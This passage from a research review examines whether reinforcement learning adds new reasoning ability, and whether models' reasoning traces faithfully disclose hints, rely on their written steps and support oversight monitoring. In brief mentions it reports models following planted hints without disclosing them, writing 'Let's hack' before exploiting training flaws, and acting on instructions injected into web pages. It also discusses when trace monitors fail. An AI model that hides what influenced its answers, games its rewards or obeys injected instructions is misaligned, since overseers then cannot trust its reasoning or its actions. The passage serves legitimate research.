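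Zhang and colleagues argue that both sides are right about different problems. They say Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, so reinforcement learning had little left to add. This is convincing for MATH-500, where the starting model already reached 96% with 256 attempts, but less so for the 821 competition problems, where it failed on 31% and had plenty of room to improve. Those problems may have been too far beyond the model's edge of competence, but nobody has measured where that edge lies for Qwen2.5-7B.

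Two 2026 papers continue the argument. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* uses a similar controlled design with reasoning puzzles. Some of its reinforcement learning problems require combinations of steps that were missing from the earlier training, and others are larger than the puzzles in that training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* contradicts Yue and colleagues in its title, which claims that ordering the training problems by difficulty can take a model beyond its original abilities.

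### How much depends on the starting model

The same reinforcement learning can work well on one model and poorly on another of the same size. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) compared 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They linked Qwen's greater improvement to the checking and backtracking it already did before training. Yue and colleagues cite three other studies suggesting that the reflective habits of R1-like models come from their starting models. If so, R1-Zero's growing use of "wait" was an existing habit becoming more common.

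Experiments with meaningless rewards also suggest that training brings out what was already there. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues found that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong, while other model families did not. A random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so the gain has to come from the update favouring something the model already tends to do. GRPO's clipping may be responsible, since it restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. If Qwen's most common approach to a problem is also its best one, making that approach more common raises its score. Contamination is another possible explanation.

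These results show that a Qwen model's higher score is poor evidence that a new training method works unless the researchers also try random rewards or a second model family. Correct rewards may still be useful.

Yadav and colleagues report a less dramatic result that also suggests training brings out existing skills. They trained Qwen2.5 models on either GSM8K's grade-school problems or the much harder MATH dataset, then tested both on MATH problems with numerical answers:

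| Model | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all of MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16.3 | 20.2 |
| 1.5B | 44.6 | 39.0 |
| 3B | 54.1 | 51.2 |

Grade-school problems can't have taught the two larger models competition mathematics, so those models presumably knew it already and needed practice at setting out a calculation. The smallest model, which knew less, did better when trained on problems like those in the test. Yadav and colleagues took only one answer per problem, so the experiment doesn't measure how many problems each model could solve given several attempts.

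Mid-training can make up for a weak starting model. In this stage, a developer continues ordinary next-token training on a narrower set of text, such as worked solutions, before beginning reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which Llama models that had gone through mid-training did about as well after reinforcement learning as stronger Qwen models. The difference between the two families is therefore unlikely to come from their architecture.

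Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training on their own model, dividing a fixed amount of computing between mid-training and reinforcement learning. The combination scored 10.8 points higher than reinforcement learning alone on the hardest problems. For problems requiring 11 to 14 operations, pass@1 was best with mostly mid-training and a little reinforcement learning, while longer problems needed more reinforcement learning. A developer who only wants reliable answers to familiar kinds of problem should probably spend more on the text the model learns from before reinforcement learning.

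### Where the two views still differ

Several of these findings fit both views. The first view predicts a higher pass@1 with an unchanged pass@k in general, and the second predicts the same result for problems that pretraining already covers. Both sides can also accept that reinforcement learning requires the model to have the basic skills already. They may disagree only about whether a chain of 18 familiar operations is a new ability, which is partly a question of wording.

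The studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve real problems that it failed hundreds of times before training. The controlled experiments suggest that it can sometimes teach a model to solve problems this hard if the model also learns from slightly easier ones, but they used a tiny model and one family of arithmetic problems. Yue and colleagues used real problems, but with larger models and fairly short training. A good test would compare a small model after long training with its starting model, giving both many attempts at each problem, using problems newer than either model, and checking the reasoning traces as well as the answers.

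The choice of k also depends on the purpose of the comparison. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, a correct solution takes about 10 million tokens on average, and the user still needs a way to recognise it. Training that raises the success rate to 50% reduces the average to 20,000 tokens. Even if training only sharpens existing ability, it still has much room to improve single-attempt results. After 450 steps, Yue and colleagues' model solved 28% of the test problems on one attempt, while its starting model could solve 69% within 256 attempts.

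## What faithfulness means, and what tests with planted hints show

Reasoning traces often leave out something that changed the answer. Researchers test for this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the trace mentions it. The results vary widely with the hint, the model and the method of judging, and there is little evidence on models under 7 billion parameters.

Many researchers treat traces as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought also present them as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI, 16 of 42 papers did so.

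### Disclosure, reliance and monitorability

People use "faithful" for several properties, and a trace can have one without the others. Disclosure is whether the trace mentions a factor that demonstrably changed the answer. Reliance is whether the answer changes when someone changes the written steps. Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect the behaviour that matters.

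*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives an invented example. A model faces a problem it can't solve, along with a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. It writes that in a dream it was supposed to multiply 8 and 2, gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. The trace gives a false source for the calculation, so it fails on disclosure. If replacing the 16 with 18 made the model answer 25, the trace would pass on reliance. It would also pass on monitorability, because a reader could see that the model hadn't solved the original problem.

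A model can also disclose a hint but write reasoning that its answer doesn't depend on. Suppose it writes that a professor suggests B, adds a paragraph of chemistry and answers B. If it still answers B after someone deletes the chemistry, the answer didn't rely on that paragraph.

### How the test works

The planted-hint test measures disclosure. With invented counts, it might go like this:

1. Ask a model 500 multiple-choice questions and record its answers.
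2. Pick a wrong option for each question and ask again, adding a hint such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C."
3. Keep only the questions where the answer switched to the hinted option. Suppose there are 150. The other 350 answers stayed the same or moved somewhere else.
4. Count the traces that mention the hint. If 90 of the 150 do, the disclosure rate is 60%.

The hint is the only difference between the two prompts, so it probably caused most of the switches. But models also change some of their answers when they get the same questions twice. If 15 of the answers would have switched to the hinted option by chance, even without the hint, there was no influence to disclose in those 15 traces, and the disclosure rate among the rest could be as high as 90 out of 135, or 67%.

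A model can change many of its answers by chance. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, the same 198 GPQA questions twice without any hint. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time.

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers in the worked examples. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that this design roughly holds the explanation constant while the answer changes, so the explanation can't be the only cause of the answer.

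Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

### Twelve open models and two judges

*Lie to Me* extends the test to 12 open-weight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Young used 300 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and all 198 from GPQA-Diamond. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. The table shows how often two automated judges, assessing the same traces, found that a trace disclosed the hint.

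| Hint | What the prompt claims | Cases | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search, then a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt give this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
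| Unethical | Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

A sixth hint, which moved the target answer to position A, rarely worked, and Young left it out of this comparison.

Young relies mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and concludes that models disclose social pressure less often than rule-breaking. One suggested reason is that developers train models to flag ethical violations, while admitting deference to an expert may conflict with training to reason independently. But by the second judge's labels, sycophancy was the most often disclosed hint, so the pattern may come from the choice of judge.

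*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) attributes the disagreement to two meanings of disclosure. The phrase search passes any trace that mentions the hint, and the panel reviews only the traces that the search didn't pass. Claude Sonnet 4 reads every trace and judges whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. A typical disputed trace includes a mention of the professor's suggestion, followed by a claim that careful analysis leads to the same answer. Among the sycophancy cases, 883 traces passed the combined search and panel but not Claude Sonnet 4's check, and 2 did the reverse.

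If the hint caused the switch, the claim of independent analysis is misleading, so the stricter reading comes closer to testing whether the trace is true. The looser reading may be enough for a reader who only needs a warning that the hint was there. Young had no human labels to show which judge makes more mistakes. The paper's overall figure for traces passed by the phrase search alone is 74.4%, but its breakdown by hint implies about 82%, so the overall figure is best ignored.

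The wording of the hints also matters. *Lie to Me* reports a disclosure rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, which is nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young notes that the hints in *Lie to Me* were more explicit, and that the unethical one told the model to use the information. Being told to use a hint may make a model more likely to mention it.

### Whether size matters

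Young concludes that training method and model family predict disclosure better than size does. These are the rates for eight of the 12 models:

| Model | Total parameters | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7B | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9B | 60.9% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32B | 81.0% | 71.9% |
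| GPT-OSS-120B | 117B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 685B | 89.9% | 97.6% |

The number of parameters a model uses per token explains only about 7% of the variation in Claude Sonnet 4's ratings. The two 32-billion-parameter models differ by 25 points, so size can't fully explain the ratings. But the sizes of only 11 models are public, and with so few models, the true correlation could still be as strong as 0.7.

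The evidence about the effect of training method is also indirect, because most families contribute one model and the models differ in data and architecture as well as training. The two OLMo models come closest to a controlled comparison of size. The larger one discloses hints far more often according to Claude Sonnet 4, but less often according to the other judge. *Lie to Me* says that the models' relative rankings are stable across the two judges, but in its own figures Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with one and seventh with the other.

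*RFEval* (2026), which inserts flawed reasoning instead of a hint, also finds that model size alone predicts faithfulness poorly. Within the Qwen family, though, the faithfulness score rises from 42% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 32 billion.

### Hints that appear only in the thinking text

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted answer and searched the reasoning trace and the answer shown to the user for keywords related to the hint. Keywords appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who reads only the answers would therefore miss most of the cases where the model mentioned the hint.

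Some of the omissions are misleading. On a question about diabetic patients, DeepSeek-R1's thinking text supported option B, but the model followed a hint and chose D. Its answer then justified D with a medical mechanism that wasn't in the thinking text.

GPT-OSS-120B didn't mention the hint in any of its 819 answers, but many were a single letter. The prompt had asked it to select exactly one option, so a bare letter doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. The keyword lists also include ordinary words such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which can easily appear in a long thinking text that never discusses the hint.

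The two papers also state different rules for choosing cases. *Lie to Me* says it required the model's answer to switch, while *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes counting any response that gave the hinted wrong answer. Given the models' error rates without hints, this looser rule should add roughly 2,000 cases in which the model had already picked that answer. But the papers' totals for the five text hints differ by only 44, so at least one paper probably didn't follow its stated rule. If both used the looser rule, the hint may not have changed the model's answer in about a fifth of the cases.

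### Models below 7 billion parameters

*ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides figures for small models trained to reason. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with imitation followed by GRPO, then told them that "an authoritative professor" had indicated the correct answer. They counted the cases where a wrong answer became right and measured how often the model mentioned the hint. The table gives the results for the models with ordinary reasoning training, the baseline for the researchers' own method.

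| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 79% | 71% | 64% | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B | 49% | 80% | 63% | 72% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 82% | 78% | 89% | 79% |

The small models disclosed the hint about two-thirds of the time, and the 4-billion-parameter model did no better overall than the one less than half its size. The AIME figures are especially imprecise, with standard deviations of 15 to 22 points across runs.

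These rates aren't comparable with those in *Lie to Me*, because the hint here gave the right answer. Models may treat helpful and harmful hints very differently. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model may also correct a mistake on a second attempt, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in METR's check. Sun and colleagues' method would count this as a failure to disclose, so the true disclosure rates may be higher.

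Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested instruction-tuned models with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, none of them trained specifically for long reasoning. The rate of disclosing the hint was at most 20% for every combination of model, dataset and hint. But their automated judge was poor. Only 36% of the traces it marked as disclosing the hint did so, and it identified only 31% of the traces that disclosed it. The false positives and missed disclosures nearly cancel out, so the low overall rate could still be about right, but the labels on individual traces are unreliable.

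Neither study tests a reasoning-trained model below 7 billion parameters with hints to wrong answers, so they can't show whether such a model is more or less likely than a large one to fail to mention a hint that misled it. They also don't cover half-billion-parameter models or specialised ones such as VibeThinker-3B.

### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. To test this, they sampled 128 responses per question and used the pass@k formula to estimate the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. With a professor's hint, this chance reached nearly 90% at k = 16 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. With hints in metadata or visual markers, more samples barely raised the chance for the three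 smaller models.

They take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, but the measure goes up with k whenever some responses mention the hint and others don't. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the measure would reach about 90% with 16 responses. A user who reads one trace would still see no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

In another, more persuasive experiment, they gave the models the original question without the hint, together with a trace written under the hint's influence that never mentioned it. This made the hinted answer more likely. The traces did not disclose the hint, but they carried part of its effect on the answer.

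METR objects that the usual hints are too easy. A model can process "the professor says C" in a single pass through its layers, so it doesn't need to write about it. METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems that have whole-number answers, which makes lucky guesses rare, and kept only those a model had failed ten times. It then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, including one that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin.

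METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. It examined 21,272 traces with clues that the model couldn't decode without writing out steps. Only three traces plausibly left out both the model's main steps and any mention of the clue. This standard is weaker than the usual one, because a trace can pass by showing the calculation without mentioning the clue. When METR counted a trace as faithful only if it acknowledged the clue, traces were unreliable even for complex clues.

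This result may be encouraging for small models, which should need to write out steps for some clues that a larger model can work out without writing them down. But METR didn't test any small models, and a model of any size can easily follow a professor's suggestion without writing out steps. METR accepts that simple behaviour, such as flattery or bias in reading a CV, may leave no sign in the trace.

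### Reading traces to oversee a model

Someone overseeing a model may care less about whether every trace is complete than about whether the traces expose bad behaviour. METR measured this by having another model, OpenAI's o3, read each problem and trace without seeing the clue. It identified 99.3% of the cases where a clue had been used and correctly cleared 96.2% of the solutions reached without one. It did nearly as well on the easiest clues, which the traces often disclosed poorly.

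Even so, most of the traces the detector flags could be honest if few traces use a clue. If 100 of 10,000 traces used one, a detector this accurate would flag 99 of them and about 376 honest ones. METR's setting was also artificial. Its prompts pushed the models to use the clues, and the honest solutions came from easier problems, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

Korbak and colleagues argue for such monitoring in general. Because the reward depends on the final answer, training puts less pressure on a model to make its trace look good. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training, or written that they were transferring money because of instructions on a website. An automated monitor could block such an action or send it to a person for review. Some false alarms are acceptable if the system can easily have the model try again.

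They recommend monitoring as an extra layer of protection, not as proof of safety. When a task doesn't require written reasoning, a model can misbehave and still leave a harmless-looking trace. They also consider hint tests only a proxy for monitorability, because the tests mostly use simple questions and don't distinguish reasoning a model must write down from reasoning it merely tends to write down. For a small model acting on a phone, a more direct test would be to plant malicious instructions in web pages and count how many harmful actions a monitor stops.

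## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

To test whether an answer depends on the reasoning trace, researchers change the written steps and see if the answer changes, or look for the answer inside the model before it appears in the text. The experiments suggest that models rely on their written steps most when they can't solve a problem without them. Small models need written steps on easier problems than large models do, but they are also worse at using them.

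### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the steps

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and interfered with its reasoning in four ways:

1. They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately.
2. They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there.
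3. They had a model that couldn't see the question reword the beginning of the reasoning, and again let the original model continue.
4. They replaced the whole text with dots.

In one question, the model has to work out what share of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. It correctly answered 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%, even though the correct option was slightly closer to 6%. Its answer therefore seems to have depended on the written steps.

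The table is sorted by how well the model did without reasoning. The last two columns are averages over all the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
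| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 11% | 20% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 7% | 15% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 5% | 11% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The more accurate the model was without reasoning, the less its answers usually depended on the reasoning. The accuracy gained from reasoning predicts this dependence less well. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but cutting it short changed about a quarter of the answers. The model's answers were probably uncertain, so the reasoning could change them without making them more accurate overall.

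Rewording the text left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests the model wasn't storing useful information in its choice of words. Dots didn't raise accuracy either. But the original texts averaged only four sentences, so these results may not hold for traces of thousands of tokens.

### Model size and answer bias

Lanham and colleagues compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save compute, they measured only how often each model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model on seven of the eight sets, and more often than every other size on six.

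They concluded that smaller models may be the better choice when faithful reasoning matters. That conclusion doesn't apply to models of 4 billion parameters or fewer. Models below 13 billion gained little or nothing from reasoning on these questions, and on most question sets they also changed their answers less often than the 13-billion-parameter model.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a flaw in the measure. A weak model that always picks option A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it looks as though it is ignoring its reasoning when it is only ignoring the question. They corrected for this by dividing by N, the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter after someone shuffles the options:

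> corrected score = (share of answers unchanged by reasoning) / N

After this correction, the weakest models, which had as few as 70 million parameters, scored low instead of high. The Llama 2 results still matched the original finding that larger models rely less on their reasoning. The corrected score also correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74, up from 0.025 before the correction), so Bentham and colleagues doubt that the corrected score measures faithfulness at all.

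The correction probably creates some of that link. The model that always picks A picks the same letter after every shuffle, so N is 1 and its corrected score is 1. A strong model might give the same answer with and without reasoning on 90% of questions. After four options are shuffled, the answer it picks has the same letter only about a quarter of the time, so N is about 0.25 and its corrected score is about 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6. The formula therefore gives higher scores to models that answer correctly, whether or not they use their reasoning.

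### Swapping boxes

Xin's box-swapping puzzle avoids this problem because it has no answer options, and a program can work out every correct step. Each puzzle puts the letters A to D in four numbered boxes and lists between 2 and 24 swaps. The prompt includes three worked examples, and the model writes the full contents of the boxes after each swap. To test whether the model relies on these written steps, Xin gives it a partial solution with the last step changed to a wrong arrangement, and lets it continue.

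Here is an invented puzzle with four swaps, with the contents of boxes 1 to 4 in order:

| Step | Correct contents | With step 2 edited |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| 1: swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| 2: swap boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | A D B C (the edit) |
| 3: swap boxes 1 and 4 | D C A B | C D B A |
| 4: swap boxes 3 and 4 | D C B A | C D A B |

A model will answer C D A B if it relies on the written steps, and D C B A if it keeps track of the boxes internally and ignores the edit. Any other answer means it lost track. Four letters have 24 possible orders, so a random guess is right 4.2% of the time.

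Xin tested 25 open models on 1,800 puzzles each, including eight training snapshots of OLMo 2 and a compressed copy of Qwen3-4B. The table shows the instruction-trained models from the other families. The last column includes only puzzles where the model's own unedited steps were correct up to the edit.

| Model | Own steps correct up to the edit | Answer follows the edit | Follows the edit when own steps were correct |
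|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23% | 18% | 44% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93% | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96% | 91% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 40% | 27% | 49% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 94% | 85% | 88% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.8% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 15% | 7% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 54% | 29% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 85% | 73% | 76% |

The pretrained versions of Qwen3 also follow the edit more often as they get larger, from 16% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters to 97% at 14 billion. From 4 billion parameters up, their rates are within three percentage points of those of the instruction-trained versions.

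Twelve models wrote correct steps at least half the time. When these models answered without writing steps, their accuracy averaged 4.1% on puzzles with four or more swaps, no better than guessing. On puzzles with two swaps, the accuracy of the instruction-trained Qwen3 models rose with size, from 9% for the smallest to 58% for the largest.

How often a model followed the edit correlated almost perfectly with how often its own steps were correct (r = 0.99 across all 25 models). A model that can't track the boxes can't carry an edit forward either, so following the edit could simply reflect skill. Xin therefore looked only at puzzles where the model's steps were correct before the edit. Among the 12 capable models, larger ones still followed the edit more often (rank correlation 0.80). Xin concludes that small models depend less on their steps even when they get them right.

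That conclusion goes too far, because following an edit also requires getting every later swap right, and the small models often made mistakes. If Qwen3-0.6B had been relying on its own tracking instead of its written steps, it would often have returned to the correct sequence. It did so in only 3% of the edited puzzles. In 55% it wrote some other wrong sequence, and in 24% it gave no usable answer. The small models in this study mostly lost track of the sequence rather than settling on an answer beforehand.

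The study has a single author and tests only one puzzle and one kind of edit. The format also encourages the model to rely on the written steps, because each line contains everything it needs for the next one and the worked examples show it how to continue. Most importantly for small reasoning models, Xin ran Qwen3 with its thinking mode off, so the results don't cover the long, self-correcting traces that come from reinforcement learning.

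### Reading the answer before it appears

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied long traces from DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and four R1 distillations with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They stopped each trace at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways.

The first method is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers inside its layers. It was trained to predict which of four options the model would end up choosing, given the hidden states for the trace so far. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, a simpler probe that read one token at a time got only 32% right. A probe that combined information from all the tokens so far got 88%, averaged over all stopping points. The same kind of probe trained on random labels got 28%, so the 88% probe wasn't just answering the questions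 itself.

The second method forces the model to answer early, as in the 2023 experiments. In the third, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the unfinished trace and gives the answer the trace seems to be leading to, or reports that the text doesn't show one yet.

On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probe could often predict R1's answer near the start of its reasoning, long before Gemini could. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder science test, the probe and Gemini improved at nearly the same rate. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the two rates, which for R1 was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the difference was 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so a gap remained on the harder test.

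They call the early part of the easy traces "performative" because the model keeps writing as if undecided. In one case, R1's probe gave over 90% confidence to one meaning of "New World Order" before the trace began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

But part of the gap comes from how the two were compared. The probe always picks an option and gets credit for a good guess, while the researchers told Gemini not to pick one unless the text showed a clear preference. An early preference can also change. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that fits Python 2. The difference between the versions came up at step 38 of the trace, and both the text and the probe switched answers.

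Among the distilled models, probe accuracy rose with model size. Averaged over the whole trace on MMLU-Redux, it was 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 64% at 7 billion, 72% at 14 billion and 73% at 32 billion, compared with 88% for R1. For the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. This suggests that larger models reach their answers to easy questions earlier and then keep writing, while the smallest is still working out its answer.

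The comparison covers only easy questions because GPQA-Diamond was too hard for the smaller distillations. The trend with model size is also uneven, with similar curves for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. In the two larger models, the probes failed at many layers, possibly because probe training was unstable.

Forced answers were much less accurate than the probe for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The researchers suspect this is because cutting off the model's reasoning abruptly is too unlike anything in its training. A study that used only forced answers could therefore overstate how much a small model depends on its trace.

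Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to stop R1 early, ending each trace once the probe reached 95% confidence. The model kept 97% of its original accuracy on MMLU-Redux and wrote 68% fewer tokens. For questions like these, most of the text comes after the model has enough information to answer.

### Which sentences matter

Even when a model needs its trace to reach the answer, many of the sentences in it may be unnecessary. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the important sentences in traces from the 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

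For each sentence, they had the model write 100 new continuations from the point just before it. They then compared the final answers of the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning with the final answers of continuations that kept the original sentence. They treated a larger difference as a sign that the sentence was more important.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It first counts four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model switches to converting the number to decimal. It gets 419,430, works out that this takes 19 bits, flags the conflict with 20, rechecks both calculations and eventually identifies the extra leading zero it had counted.

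The chance of a correct final answer rises sharply once the model has written sentence 13, even though that sentence contains no result. Forcing an immediate answer at that point would miss the sentence's importance, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. Across all 20 traces, calculations looked most important when the model had to answer immediately, while plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking, looked most important when it wrote a new continuation. Once the model has decided on a method, it usually produces the same calculation again if the original is removed.

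Bogdan and colleagues checked this by hiding each sentence from the model's attention and measuring the effect on later sentences. The two methods agreed in 19 of the 20 traces, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. The study was also small and used problems the model found hard, where self-correction is more likely to be useful.

*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025) covers eleven models from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters and scores each reasoning step by its effect on the final answer. Steps that affect the answer alternate with "decorative" steps, which look useful but have almost no effect. Over 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6, a very large model, wrote on the MATH dataset were decorative. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left performance largely intact.

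A low score doesn't prove that a step is decorative. The invented digit-sum trace from earlier reaches 54 by correcting an overcount, then reaches it again by counting directly. Deleting either part leaves the answer at 54, so both could look decorative, even though the answer depends on having at least one of them. A check that finds no error also leaves the answer unchanged, but it might have changed the answer if there had been an error.

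Boppana and colleagues found some evidence that self-correction is usually genuine. In R1's MMLU-Redux traces, backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations occurred in 4.5% of steps when the probe wasn't confident throughout, and in 2.0% when it was. A model that has already settled on its answer therefore still occasionally writes "wait". They found no consistent pattern in whether the text or the probe changed first.

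Steps near the end tend to matter least. Xin cites work by Ye and colleagues (2026), who corrupted individual steps and found that corrupting late ones had little effect on the model's confidence in its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that the influence of steps vanishes between 70% and 85% of the way through the trace. The model may usually have found its answer by then and spend the rest of the trace checking it or writing it up.

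Tests that delete or edit the written steps can also miss a model's reliance on knowledge stored in its parameters, since the model may be able to recreate a missing step. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) therefore changes the parameters so that the model forgets the content of one step. After the model forgot certain steps, its reasoning supported a different answer, which is good evidence that it had been using that information. But people didn't find the most influential steps plausible as explanations.

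### Recovering from a wrong step

In mathematics, larger models seem to rely less on wrong steps. Xin describes *Fragile Thoughts*, in which Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) put errors into the reasoning of 13 models. Larger models lost much less accuracy than smaller ones, which looks like the opposite of the box-swapping result.

Xin's explanation is that a model can spot one kind of error more easily than the other. If a trace says "17 × 6 = 112", it contains both numbers, so the model can recalculate the product. But a wrong arrangement of boxes looks as valid as the correct one, and to detect it the model would have to redo all the earlier swaps without writing anything down.

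A strong model can rely heavily on its trace and still correct obvious mistakes in it. So if researchers edit the trace and the answer stays the same, that is weak evidence that the model ignored the trace, unless they also check whether it corrected the error.

### When the model has to write

The necessity argument could reconcile these results. Emmons and colleagues (2025), as described in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026), distinguish two roles for a trace. If the model can reach its answer without writing out steps, the trace may be a justification added afterwards. If it can't, it has to do the calculation in the text, where a reader can see it. The second case has the same basis as the theorems on serial computation.

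Emmons and colleagues tested whether Gemini models' answers depend on their written steps by giving the models hints that pointed to wrong answers. Simple hints gave the answer directly in the question's metadata, while complex hints gave a rule that the model had to work through. The models often followed the simple hints without mentioning them. They rarely followed the complex ones, and when they did, they often wrote out the steps.

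Dhoot and colleagues repeated the test on 11 models, using only questions each model could usually answer correctly. Models secretly followed simple hints 3 to 38 percentage points more often than expected by chance. With complex hints, this excess fell close to zero for most models. The highest was 17 points, for Qwen3.5-122B, though that model received a different kind of complex hint. The researchers acknowledge that a model may ignore a complex hint because it can't decode the hint or because it is less willing to use the hint after reasoning about it.

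They then measured necessity directly, as a model's accuracy at decoding a hint with a trace minus its accuracy without one. Necessity varied widely between models, even on the same task. For hints based on multiplying large numbers, the trace added at most 12 points for Claude Opus 4.8 but 44 to 56 for GPT-5.5. Most models could solve the logic puzzles without a trace, but GPT-OSS-120B needed one.

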